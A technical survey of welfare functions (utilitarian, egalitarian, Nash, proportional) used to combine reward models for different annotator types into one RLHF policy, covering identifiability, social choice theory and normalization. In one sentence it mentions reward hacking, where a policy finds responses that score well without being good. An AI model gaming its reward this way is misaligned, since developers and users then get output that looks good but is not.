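# Welfare functions for combining the rewards of different annotator types into one policy

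## From several reward models to one policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Annotators read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is straightforward when annotators have similar standards. If different groups have different standards, the developer ends up with several reward models but still has only one policy to train. A welfare function, which economists use to rank outcomes for a whole society, combines the reward models' scores into a single training target.

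### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against that reward model. These steps are now part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, the preference stage mostly handles style, along with other preferences that are hard to quantify. These preferences can't be checked against a correct answer, so reasonable annotators can continue to disagree about them.

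Let x be a prompt and y1 and y2 two responses to it. A reward model r gives each response a number, r(x,y). The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ increases from 0 to 1 and equals one half at t = 0. Two responses with equal rewards are therefore equally likely to be chosen, while a response whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen in about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 in about 95%. To fit the model, the developer adjusts r to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the recorded comparisons. This loss is close to zero for a pair that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin and large for a pair that it ranks incorrectly by a wide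 margin. Because the formula uses only differences between rewards, comparisons don't determine a reward's absolute level.

The language model itself, in this setting, is a policy π: a rule that gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the usual training objective as

maximize over π: E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

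The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the new policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how heavily this difference is penalized.

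There are good reasons to keep the KL penalty despite this drawback. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the reference policy as a strong baseline that carries prior knowledge and safe behaviour. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) says the penalty is also meant to keep the model fluent and prevent reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that score well without being good. The underlying problem, as Lambert points out, is that the reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, and optimizing hard against a proxy goes wrong.

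If training reaches the exact optimum, π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), a result that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give in slightly different notation in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses equal probability, and their rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0. With β = 0.5, the trained policy gives them probabilities of 63%, 28% and 9%. With β = 0.1, it gives the first response 98% and the second nearly all of the rest. A light penalty (a small β) thus makes a response with a modest lead in reward almost certain to be chosen, and Halpern and colleagues warn that it magnifies small errors of aggregation in the same way.

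### Annotator types, and the case for one policy

All of this assumes that a single reward function underlies everyone's comparisons. An annotator type is a group of annotators whose comparisons can be described by one shared reward model, and the type reward r_k(x,y) is the score that the model for type k gives to response y. In the film-review data that Chakraborty and colleagues use, for instance, a majority cares about positive sentiment and hardly at all about length, while a minority wants concise answers and is indifferent to sentiment. Statistical methods can recover such types from the comparisons. For example, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, fit several reward models at once and assign each annotator to the one that makes that annotator's choices most probable. A type need not be a demographic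 group, since meaningful variation can persist among people of similar background, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) observe in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*.

A developer with a reward model for each type could train a separate policy for each and send each user to the right one, instead of training a single policy for everyone. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes a version of this that adapts the system to a particular user's preferences at test time, and half of the work by Park and colleagues is about personalized models.

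Some outputs have to be shared, such as a statement written on behalf of a committee or a decision that binds everyone. Wu and Bodhwani grant that aggregation is useful where a system must ultimately choose one action. Park and colleagues also imagine a regulator that mandates a single model for the public good. A single policy can also be useful when new users arrive without a label, because the system has to answer before it knows their type.

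Combining the types' rewards into one policy does lose something. Wu and Bodhwani stress that finding one broadly acceptable response is a different aim from representing the range of views in a population and how common each is. But a developer cannot avoid aggregation by ignoring the types. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* that a pooled reward model, fitted to everybody's comparisons without the type labels, also combines the conflicting preferences, by whatever rule is implicit in the fitting procedure.

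### What one policy can offer each type

The value to type k of a policy π is the average type reward that the policy earns:

V_k(π) = E[r_k(x,y)], with x drawn from the prompts and y from π(·|x).

Every policy therefore produces a list of values, (V_1(π), V_2(π), …), one for each type. The reward models affect the choice of policy only through these lists.

In this example, 80% of the population is type 1 and 20% is type 2. A single prompt has three possible responses, which give each type the following rewards.

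| Response | Reward to type 1 (80%) | Reward to type 2 (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

Type 1 likes A best and type 2 likes C best. B is a fairly good second choice for both. We leave out the KL penalty for now.

We can plot each policy as a point, with its value to type 1 on the horizontal axis and its value to type 2 on the vertical axis. Always answering A gives (1, 0), always answering B gives (0.6, 0.7), and always answering C gives (0, 1). B lies above and to the right of the straight line from A to C. A policy may also randomize. If it answers A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, its list of values is (0.9, 0.175), a quarter of the way along the line from A to B. Mixtures of the three responses fill the triangle with corners A, B and C. This triangle is the attainable set, the set of all lists of values that some policy can achieve.

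The attainable set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. This holds in general because V_k is an average, so a policy that follows π with probability λ and π′ otherwise gives type k a value of λV_k(π) + (1 − λ)V_k(π′). A cap on the KL divergence shrinks the set but leaves it convex, because a mixture of two policies within the cap is also within the cap.

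Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that language models already randomize by sampling their responses. They add that fairness may count against always giving the same answer to a controversial question. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, restrict their guarantees for learned rewards to deterministic policies, a restriction that would reduce the triangle in the example above to its three corners.

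A policy that answers A half the time and C half the time gives each type an average reward of 0.5, even though every response gives one type a reward of 0. Some work therefore applies the welfare function to realized outcomes and then averages the results. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) does this in a study of when an AI tool should ask its user for clarification. The reward-aggregation method of Park and colleagues likewise combines the rewards for each response before the policy trains on them. The order doesn't matter for a weighted sum, but it can change the result for a rule based on the worst-off type. In this example, the lower of the two types' average rewards is 0.5, while the average of the lowest reward for each response is 0.

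A policy is Pareto efficient if no other attainable policy raises the value to one type without lowering the value to another. The even mixture of A and C, which gives (0.5, 0.5), is inefficient because B gives both types more. In the example, the efficient policies form a bent line, the frontier, from A to B to C. The edge that joins A directly to C is inefficient except at its ends. Moving along the frontier from A to B lowers the value to type 1 by 0.4 and raises the value to type 2 by 0.7. Moving from B to C lowers the value to type 1 by a further 0.6 and raises the value to type 2 by only 0.3. Halpern and colleagues treat the corresponding condition on reward models, that a response everybody prefers should get the higher score, as a baseline that every standard voting rule meets. Pareto efficiency is a weak requirement because A, B and C all meet it, so it gives no basis for choosing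 between them.

### Welfare functions

A welfare function W makes that choice. It takes the list of values and returns one number, and training then looks for the policy with the highest number. With type weights w_k that sum to 1, and a zero point d_k that marks the reward at which type k has gained nothing, the main candidates are these:

- The utilitarian rule maximizes the weighted sum of the values, Σ w_k V_k(π).
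- The egalitarian rule, or max-min, maximizes the lowest value to any type.
- The Nash rule maximizes the weighted product of the gains, Π (V_k(π) − d_k)^(w_k).
- The proportional rule gives each type influence over the policy in proportion to its share of the population.

(The Nash rule has nothing to do with "Nash learning from human feedback", a training method that seeks the equilibrium of a game between policies.)

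These rules disagree, and so can two versions of the same rule. If the utilitarian rule weights each type by its size, A scores 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.80, B scores 0.62 and C scores 0.20, so A wins. With equal weights, A and C score 0.50 each and B scores 0.65, so B wins. The preferences are the same in both calculations, but weighting by size counts each person equally, while equal weights count each type equally regardless of how many people it contains.

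Three of the rules belong to one family. For positive values, the isoelastic or power-mean family is

W_p(V) = (Σ w_k V_k^p)^(1/p), for p ≤ 1 and p ≠ 0.

At p = 1 this is the weighted sum. As p approaches 0 it becomes the weighted product Π V_k^(w_k), which is the Nash rule with every zero point at 0, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum, where the weights drop out. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The plain average is 2 for both, but the geometric mean is 2 for the first response and about 1.73 for the second, and the minimum is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Lowering p penalises inequality more heavily, so *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) indexes the same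 family by inequality aversion, equal to 1 − p, which is 0 for the sum, 1 for the product and infinity for the minimum. No value of p gives the proportional rule, because that rule constrains how much influence each type has.

Bakker and colleagues cite the result that any welfare function meeting six desirable conditions belongs to the isoelastic family. Park and colleagues start from a similar list, including symmetry (relabelling the individuals changes nothing), the independence of unconcerned agents (someone who fares equally under two options does not affect how they rank) and the Pigou-Dalton principle, which favours transfers from the better-off to the worse-off. But they require that the choice stay the same when a constant is added to all the rewards, whereas in the isoelastic family it stays the same when the rewards are all multiplied by a positive constant. This gives them the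 formula (1/α) log of the average of exp(α r_i). Like the isoelastic family, it runs from the mean, at α = 0, to the minimum, but it does not include the product. The choice between the two families therefore depends on whether one treats the zero point or the scale of the rewards as meaningless.

Bakker and colleagues explicitly assume, for simplicity, that preferences are cardinal and comparable between people. Cardinal means that the size of a difference in reward is meaningful, and comparable means that one unit of reward counts the same for every person. The sums above need both properties because they treat a point of reward to type 1 and a point to type 2 as the same unit. The product and the other power means also need a meaningful zero. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to all rewards to keep them positive, and they acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different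 policy.

### How the idea entered RLHF

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind introduced welfare functions to the fine-tuning of language models. Groups of British participants wrote their opinions on political questions, a 70-billion-parameter model drafted statements they might all accept, and a reward model predicted how far each participant would agree with each draft. A welfare function then used these individual predictions to rank the finished drafts. Three papers that appeared within about three months in early 2024 considered types instead of individuals, and training one policy for several types at once. Chakraborty and colleagues inferred hidden groups from the comparisons and proposed the max-min objective. Zhong and colleagues assumed the groups were already labelled and analyzed the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian objectives. Park and colleagues, who describe the other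 two papers as independent of their own, studied both personalization and aggregation, and asked what happens when annotators misreport their preferences to influence the result.

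## What comparisons reveal about a type's reward, and what they leave open

The running example treated type 2's reward of 0.7 for response B as known, but in practice a developer has to estimate such numbers from comparisons, which don't determine a reward's absolute level. Comparisons give some information about the reward's scale, but that information mixes how much a type cares about a difference with how consistently its members answer. This causes little trouble with a single reward model, but a welfare function weighs one type's reward against another's, so the missing information can change which policy it selects.

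### The unknown shift

Take type k's reward and add an amount c_k(x) that may depend on the prompt but not on the response. The probability that a member of type k prefers y1 to y2 becomes

σ([r_k(x,y1) + c_k(x)] − [r_k(x,y2) + c_k(x)]) = σ(r_k(x,y1) − r_k(x,y2)),

which is the same as before. Every possible set of comparisons is equally probable under the two rewards, so no amount of data can tell them apart. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, list the usual ways of fixing the constant: make the utilities of all the items sum to zero, or set the utility of one chosen item to zero. Both are conventions.

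For language models there is a separate unknown constant for every prompt, because annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt. A neural network still outputs a particular level for each prompt, but that level comes from the network's design and training, not from the annotators' judgments. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt. Comparisons across prompts would link the levels of different prompts and leave one unknown constant per type. That constant would remain because each annotator judges by the standards of one type, so no comparison is between type 1's reward and type 2's.

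When there is only one reward, the shift does not affect which policy is best, with or without a KL penalty, because it raises every policy's average reward by the same amount.

### What the fitted scale measures

Multiplying a reward changes the predictions. Doubling a reward gap of 1 raises the predicted probability of choosing the higher-reward option from 73% to 88%, and with enough data we can tell which is right. The fit therefore determines the spread of the rewards, but it is hard to say what that spread measures.

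The Bradley-Terry formula follows from a simple account of noisy judgment, which Sun and colleagues set out. An annotator perceives the utility of each response with some random error and picks the response that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with spread b, the probability of choosing y1 is σ((u(y1) − u(y2))/b). The usual formula sets b to 1, and the utilities absorb the difference. Let u_k be the utility that type k really attaches to a response, and let γ_k = 1/b_k be the type's precision, which is high when its members answer consistently. The fitted reward is then

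r_k(x,y) = γ_k · u_k(x,y) + c_k(x).

The comparisons depend only on the product of a type's precision and its utilities, so a type with twice the utilities and half the precision would produce the same comparisons.

Suppose two types have equally strong preferences, each with a utility gap of 1 between the response it wants and the alternative. Type 1 has a precision of 2 and type 2 a precision of 0.5. Type 1's members then choose their preferred response 88% of the time and type 2's only 62% of the time, and the fitted gaps are 2 and 0.5. If the types want opposite responses, the utilitarian rule chooses the one type 1 wants unless type 2 has more than four times type 1's weight, or more than 80% of the total. Type 1's fitted gap is four times as large only because its members answer more consistently. They might have been more attentive or more familiar with the subject.

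A more elaborate statistical model doesn't solve the problem. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate precision for each annotator, after fixing the average precision at 1. This works because all the annotators share one list of scores, so if one person's choices between the same items are more lopsided than another's, the difference must be in precision. The method could tell careful annotators from careless ones within a type, where everyone shares a reward, but it could not compare precision between types, because their rewards differ by definition.

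Another approach is to assume equal precision, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) does while giving each user their own utilities between 0 and 1. Equal precision would make the fitted scales comparable, but comparisons alone cannot confirm it.

Even within one type, the fitted reward gaps may not reflect how much better one answer is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) describes two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone chooses the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements the same importance. The paper also reports that the model poorly predicted the numerical judgments annotators gave when asked directly.

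The inferred reward gaps also depend on the assumed noise distribution. With Gumbel errors, a response that wins 99.9% of comparisons has 6.9 times the reward lead of one that wins 73%. With normal errors, which Sun and colleagues also describe, the ratio is about 5.

### Scale that comes from the data set

Unanimous choices can create differences in scale that are unrelated to how strong anyone's preferences are or how carefully they chose. Suppose every member of a type who compares A with B chooses A. With n such comparisons and a fitted reward gap of g, the total loss is n · log(1 + e^(−g)). This keeps falling as g grows, so no finite gap fits best. Gölz and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every response wins at least one comparison against every other. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites a weaker classical condition, which requires a chain of wins from each response to every other.

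Small types are more likely to violate either condition. If a type chooses A 88% of the time, the chance that all its comparisons favour A is about 28% with ten comparisons and about three in a million with a hundred.

Developers keep rewards finite through regularization, for example by stopping training early or penalizing large values. The penalty then helps determine the scale of the rewards. If the penalty on a reward gap g is g²/2, a type with ten unanimous comparisons gets a fitted gap of about 1.6, while a type with a thousand gets about 5.2. The second type has three times the influence only because it supplied more data. Larger types usually supply more comparisons, so a developer who also weights types by size would in effect count size twice.

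Types are only approximately uniform, and disagreement within a type shrinks its fitted reward. If half of a type has a reward gap of 3 between two responses and the other half has a gap of −1, the average gap is 1. The first half chooses the first response 95% of the time and the second half chooses it 27% of the time, so it wins 61% of the type's comparisons, which corresponds to a fitted gap of only 0.45. Disagreement can also give the fitted gap the wrong sign. If the subgroup with the gap of 3 makes up 30% of the type, the average gap is still positive, at 0.2, but the first response wins only 47% of comparisons, so the fitted gap is negative.

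The cause is the S-shape of σ, which flattens for strong preferences. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same effect limits what any method can achieve for a mixed population. If each user supplies one unlabelled comparison, then for any method there are populations where the best available average utility is at least about β/2 times what the method delivers, where β is the common precision. Sorting annotators into types reduces this loss to the extent that each type is uniform.

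### The running example, shifted and rescaled

Suppose the true rewards are those in the example, (1, 0) for A, (0.6, 0.7) for B and (0, 1) for C, but the fit stretches type 2's rewards. Weighting the types by size gives these utilitarian scores.

| Type 2's reward multiplied by | A | B | C | Utilitarian choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.20 | A |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.00 | B |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.88 | 2.00 | C |

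The choice moves from A to B once the factor exceeds about 2.3, and from B to C once it exceeds 8. The fourfold difference in precision from the earlier example would be enough to move it from A to B. Multiplying type 2's reward by 4 has the same effect as giving the two types equal weight, so an error in scale acts as a hidden change in the type weights.

An example from Zhong and colleagues is even more sensitive to errors in scale. Half the population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1, so all three score 1/2 under the utilitarian rule. If the first half's fitted rewards are 10% too large, A wins with 0.55, against 0.525 for B and 0.50 for C.

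Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because any increasing transformation of the reward has the same best response. This holds for a single reward if the system outputs the highest-scoring response. It fails when the rewards of two types are combined. If type 1's reward for B rises from 0.6 to 0.9, type 1 still ranks A above B and B above C, but B's utilitarian score rises from 0.62 to 0.86 and overtakes A's 0.80.

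Adding a separate constant to each type's rewards doesn't change which response the utilitarian rule chooses. For example, adding 1 to all of type 2's rewards adds 0.2 to every response's score. But these shifts can change the egalitarian rule's choice. Among the three original responses, it picks B, whose lower reward is 0.6. If we subtract 1 from type 2's rewards, A, B and C give the types (1, −1), (0.6, −0.3) and (0, 0). Type 2 now looks worse off almost everywhere, so the rule chooses type 2's favourite, C. If we add 1 instead, the responses give (1, 1), (0.6, 1.7) and (0, 2). Type 1 now looks worse off almost everywhere, so the rule chooses A. Both results also hold when policies can randomize. Since the fit doesn't constrain this constant at all, the egalitarian rule could select any of the three responses.

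Rescaling also affects the egalitarian rule, though in this example the effect appears only with randomized policies. With the original rewards, the best randomized policy answers B about 91% of the time and A about 9%, which gives each type an expected reward of 0.64. When type 2's rewards are multiplied by 10, a small chance of B is enough to bring type 2 up to type 1's level, so the best policy answers A about 86% of the time.

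Under the Nash rule with both zero points at 0, the policy that maximizes V_1^0.8 · V_2^0.2 answers A half the time and B half the time. Multiplying type 2's rewards by 10 multiplies the product by 10^0.2 for every policy, so the choice stays the same. Adding 1 to type 2's rewards changes the choice to A, because type 2 now appears to gain substantially under every policy. If the developer instead measures type 2's gain by subtracting its reward under a fixed benchmark policy, the added 1 appears in both terms and cancels.

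| Rule | Same choice after separate shifts? | Same choice after separate rescalings? | What it compares between types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, fixed weights | Yes | No | Differences in reward |
| Egalitarian | No | No | Levels of reward |
| Nash, raw values multiplied | No | Yes | Percentage changes from a fixed zero |
| Nash, gains over a benchmark policy multiplied | Yes | Yes | Percentage changes in gain |
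| Proportional, each type's favourite response chosen with probability equal to its share | Yes | Yes | Shares of the population |

The entry for the proportional rule covers its simplest version, which uses only each type's top choice. All the entries leave out the KL penalty. With the penalty included, even doubling every type's reward together can change the policy that the utilitarian and egalitarian rules choose, since it has the same effect as halving β.

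The unknown shift also means that developers can't meaningfully report the percentage difference between two scores. A's utilitarian score of 0.80 is 29% higher than B's 0.62. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the comparisons unchanged, but the scores become 1.80 and 1.62, a difference of 11%. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, prove that for a weighted sum only ratios of differences are meaningful. Developers can therefore report that A's lead over C is 1.43 times B's lead over C, because the shift doesn't change that ratio.

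### What economists know about comparing utilities

Economists reached the same problem from another direction. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could turn individual rankings of at least three options into a social ranking under four conditions, which Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, restates:

- The method must produce a complete and consistent ranking whatever the individuals' rankings are.
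- If everyone prefers one option to another, so must the social ranking.
- The social ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No individual may be a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the social ranking.

Arrow proved that no method meets all four. His individuals supply only rankings, which don't show how strongly they prefer one option to another. In 1970 Amartya Sen asked whether utility numbers would help. He classified the information in such numbers by the transformations that leave it unchanged. Utilities are cardinal but noncomparable if we can replace each person's utility u_i with a_i·u_i + b_i, choosing any positive a_i and any b_i separately for each person, without changing the information. A developer who has fitted type rewards but doesn't know their precisions or shifts is in exactly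 this position.

Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still holds when utilities are cardinal but not comparable between people. For one person, cardinal utility adds information to a ranking only when there are three or more options. It can tell us, for example, that type 1 places B 60% of the way from C up to A. Under independence, the ranking of A against B cannot depend on C. We can then rescale the two remaining numbers, such as 1 for A and 0.6 for B, to any other pair in the same order. Multiplying by 25 and subtracting 15, for instance, gives 10 and 0. Only the order remains, so Arrow's theorem applies. Normalization generally avoids the theorem by giving up independence. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for dividing each person's costs by their range over all the options.

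Rules become available once people's utilities can be compared in some way. In 1977 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers considered the case where differences in utility are comparable but levels are not, so everyone has the same a but may have a different b. They showed that the only methods meeting the conditions are weighted sums, with equal weights if the method must also treat individuals alike. Using the same a for every annotator type assumes that the types are equally precise. A developer who adds up fitted rewards makes this assumption, stated or not.

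The opposite case allows comparisons of levels but not of differences. One can say that type 1 is worse off than type 2, but not by how much. Roberts (1980) explains that social welfare must then equal the utility of a single individual in each option. If individuals must be treated equally, this individual is picked by position, such as the worst-off, the second worst-off or the best-off. The egalitarian rule needs a further equity condition, that a worse-off individual counts at least as much as a better-off one. Without it, a rule that maximizes the utility of the best-off would also qualify. Shilov and colleagues mention this condition only in a footnote in their version of the theorem. The egalitarian rule therefore requires a moral premise as well as comparable levels, and annotators' comparisons reveal nothing about the level of a type's reward.

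If both levels and differences are comparable, the permitted rules include mixtures, such as the average plus a fraction of the worst-off individual's value. However, these rules cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. Roberts gives the example of two people for whom utilities of (10, 10) and (8, 14) are equally good. Shrinking or stretching the scale then forces (9, 12) and (6, 18) to be as good as (10, 10) too. Most of the power means from the previous section do become more averse to inequality as it grows, but they need more information, namely a common unit and a true zero.

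Whether the rewards of different annotator types are comparable is partly a matter of fact and partly a decision. Shilov and colleagues discuss commuters with journeys of different lengths. One could treat their delays as comparable because everyone has 24 hours in a day, or refuse the comparison because some commuters chose a long journey in exchange for a larger house. When one annotator type reports much stronger preferences than another, a developer similarly has to decide whether to treat those strengths as comparable.

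People will disagree about how the types' stakes compare, so asking them leaves the problem of merging their answers. *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Roberts, 1996) studies how to merge such conflicting judgments. Under mild restrictions, if the judgments concern only levels and differences, the merged result must follow a single person's judgments. If they also include a true zero, the result is a weighted product of the individual judgments.

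In his later essay, Roberts distinguishes meaningless information from information that is merely unavailable. If there is no fact about whether type 1 cares more than type 2, more data cannot get around the impossibility theorems. If there is such a fact but choices between two responses don't record it, richer data might. The second possibility is more hopeful for RLHF, where annotators could also rate how important a difference is. But these ratings may not be comparable either, because one type's "very important" may not mean the same as another's.

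### Does the Nash rule avoid the problem?

The table shows that the Nash rule, when given a benchmark, is unaffected by separate shifts and rescalings of each type's reward, so it seems to offer a solution. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) recommend it for this reason in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*. They want to allocate resources such as fast highway lanes among people whose needs are not comparable, and they state that only the Nash rule then satisfies both the Pareto condition and independence.

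Taken literally, this contradicts Sen's theorem and differs from the theorem that Elokda and colleagues cite for it. In the version by Shilov and colleagues, no rule satisfies both conditions when utilities are cardinal and noncomparable. They obtain the Nash rule only by weakening independence so that the ranking of two options may also depend on a fixed benchmark option. Elokda and colleagues acknowledge that the result fails without a benchmark, but not that relying on one means giving up full independence.

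The benchmark supplies the third option that Sen's argument excluded. With d_k as the value that type k gets from the benchmark, the ratio

(V_k(π) − d_k) / (V_k(π′) − d_k)

stays the same however we shift or rescale the type's reward. The Nash rule raises each type's ratio to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and prefers π to π′ if the product exceeds 1. With equal weights, doubling one type's gain therefore makes up exactly for halving another's. This requires no common unit of utility, but it is still a judgment about how to trade one type's interests against another's. Someone who thinks that type 2's stakes are trivial has no reason to accept it.

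Shilov and colleagues give a second derivation of the Nash rule that keeps full independence but requires each individual's utility to have a fixed, meaningful zero, which comparisons do not provide. Their benchmark theorem is also demanding, because the benchmark must be at least as bad for everyone as any other option. None of the three responses in the example qualifies, because A is the worst for type 2 and C is the worst for type 1. The developer would need another option, perhaps a refusal to answer, and would have to find out how each type rates it against A, B and C.

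The choice of benchmark strongly affects the Nash policy. With zero points of 0, the Nash policy in the example answers A and B equally often. If the benchmark is instead a reference policy that gives A, B and C equal probability, the zero points become 0.53 for type 1 and 0.57 for type 2, and the Nash policy answers B about 88% of the time and A the rest. This benchmark violates the theorem's condition, but it is an obvious choice in RLHF.

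## Normalization: choosing a zero point and a unit for each type

Comparisons do not determine a reward's zero point or scale, so normalization must choose them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of compromise between agents with different goals, describes a common method, which is to shift and rescale each agent's utility function and then maximize a weighted sum. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports using a weighted sum. Roughly, it shows that a rational compromise respecting unanimous preferences must maximize some weighted sum of utilities, but it does not determine the weights. The choice of unit partly determines them, because dividing type k's reward by a unit s_k changes its weight in the sum from w_k to w_k/s_k.

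In the table, E_ref, the mean and the standard deviation (sd) are computed over the reference policy's responses to a prompt, and the minimum, maximum and sum over a set of candidate responses.

| Scheme | New reward for response y | Zero point | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the minimum | r_k(y) − min r_k | Worst candidate | As fitted |
| Subtract the reference average | r_k(y) − E_ref[r_k] | Average reference response | As fitted |
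| Log-partition shift | r_k(y) − β log E_ref[exp(r_k/β)] | Best penalized value for type k alone | As fitted |
| Bounded parameters plus a constant | θ_k · φ(y) + C_0, length of θ_k at most B | Set by C_0 | Capped |
| Variance normalization | r_k(y) / sd | Left open | One standard deviation |
| Z-score | (r_k(y) − mean) / sd | Average reference response | One standard deviation |
| Range normalization | (r_k(y) − min) / (max − min) | Worst candidate | Gap from worst to best |
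| Unit sum | (r_k(y) − min) / sum of (r_k − min) | Worst candidate | Total over all candidates |
| Sigmoid against a baseline y_0 | σ(r_k(y) − r_k(y_0)) | Baseline scores ½ | Capped between 0 and 1 |
| Two anchors a_0 and a_1 | (r_k(y) − r_k(a_0)) / (r_k(a_1) − r_k(a_0)) | Anchor a_0 | Gap between the anchors |

### Where to put the zero

Subtracting each type's minimum reward makes every value at least zero, which the Nash rule requires. It also treats every type's worst response as equally bad. That response is hard to find for a language model, because the model can output any string. In practice, a developer takes the lowest reward in a sample of responses, and a larger sample will usually contain a lower one.

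Subtracting the reference policy's average reward is easier, because a developer can estimate the average from ordinary outputs. But this assumes that the types are equally well off under the existing model, which favors whichever type the model already serves. Suppose the reference policy answers A almost every time, making the zero points close to 1 for type 1 and 0 for type 2. The gains for the two types are then about (0, 0) from A, (−0.4, 0.7) from B and (−1, 1) from C, so the egalitarian rule selects A. More generally, if the reference policy is Pareto efficient, no other policy gives every type a gain, so maximizing the lowest gain keeps the reference policy.

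*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) explains why max-min training needs some zero point. If one type's fitted reward is lower than every other type's for every possible response, the max-min policy is the one that serves that type best, and the other types have no influence. The arbitrary constant in the fit may be the only cause. In the running example, subtracting 1 from type 2's rewards had this effect and moved the egalitarian choice from B to C.

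Their remedy is the log-partition shift, which subtracts β log E_ref[exp(r_k/β)] from type k's rewards. This amount is the highest average reward minus KL penalty that any policy could achieve for type k alone. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives A, B and C equal probability, a policy trained only for type 1 has an average reward of 0.80 and a KL penalty of 0.12, so type 1's zero point is 0.68. Type 2's is 0.71. The normalized rewards for types 1 and 2 are about (0.32, −0.71) for A, (−0.08, −0.01) for B and (−0.68, 0.29) for C. The egalitarian rule therefore chooses B, whatever constants the fit included.

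Once the KL penalty is included, this normalization makes type k's score for a policy π equal to −β · KL(π ‖ π_k), where π_k is the policy trained for type k alone. Each type's score therefore measures how far the shared policy is from that type's own policy, and max-min training minimizes the largest of these distances. *MPO* uses the same relationship to build the shared policy by mixing the separately trained ones. The normalization assumes that each type would be equally well off with its own ideal policy.

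Wang, Gui and colleagues say that the shift puts the rewards on a shared scale, and they prove that the ranges of any two normalized rewards overlap. The shift does rule out the case they worry about, where one type's reward is lower than another's everywhere, because it makes the reference policy's average of exp(reward/β) equal 1 for every type. But subtracting a constant from each prompt's rewards doesn't change the gaps between responses, so a type with a stretched reward can still largely determine the max-min policy. For example, if we multiply type 2's rewards by 10 before applying the shift, the normalized rewards become (0.32, −9.45) for A, (−0.08, −2.45) for B and (−0.68, 0.55) for C, and the egalitarian choice among the three moves to C.

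Whether stretching type 2's rewards helps type 1 or type 2 depends on where the zeros are. With zeros at the bottom of each range, the stretch made type 2 look better off, which helped type 1. The log-partition shift puts the zeros near the top, so the same stretch makes type 2's losses look much larger, which helps type 2.

### The constant C_0

Zhong and colleagues fix the zero by adding the same positive constant, C_0, to every type's reward. They write type k's reward as θ_k · φ(x,y) + C_0, where φ is a list of features that describes the prompt and response, and θ_k is the list of weights type k gives those features. The features have length at most L and the weights length at most B, so θ_k · φ(x,y) lies between −BL and BL, and setting C_0 above BL keeps every reward positive. Although C_0 cancels from every comparison, it can change which policy the welfare function selects, so their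 guarantees hold only for the chosen value of C_0.

In the running example, a small shift in the zero point changes which answer the Nash rule chooses. Suppose the policy must always give the same answer and the rule uses the 80/20 weights. B beats A by 0.72 to 0.68 when 0.1 is added to all rewards, but A beats B by 0.84 to 0.82 when 0.2 is added.

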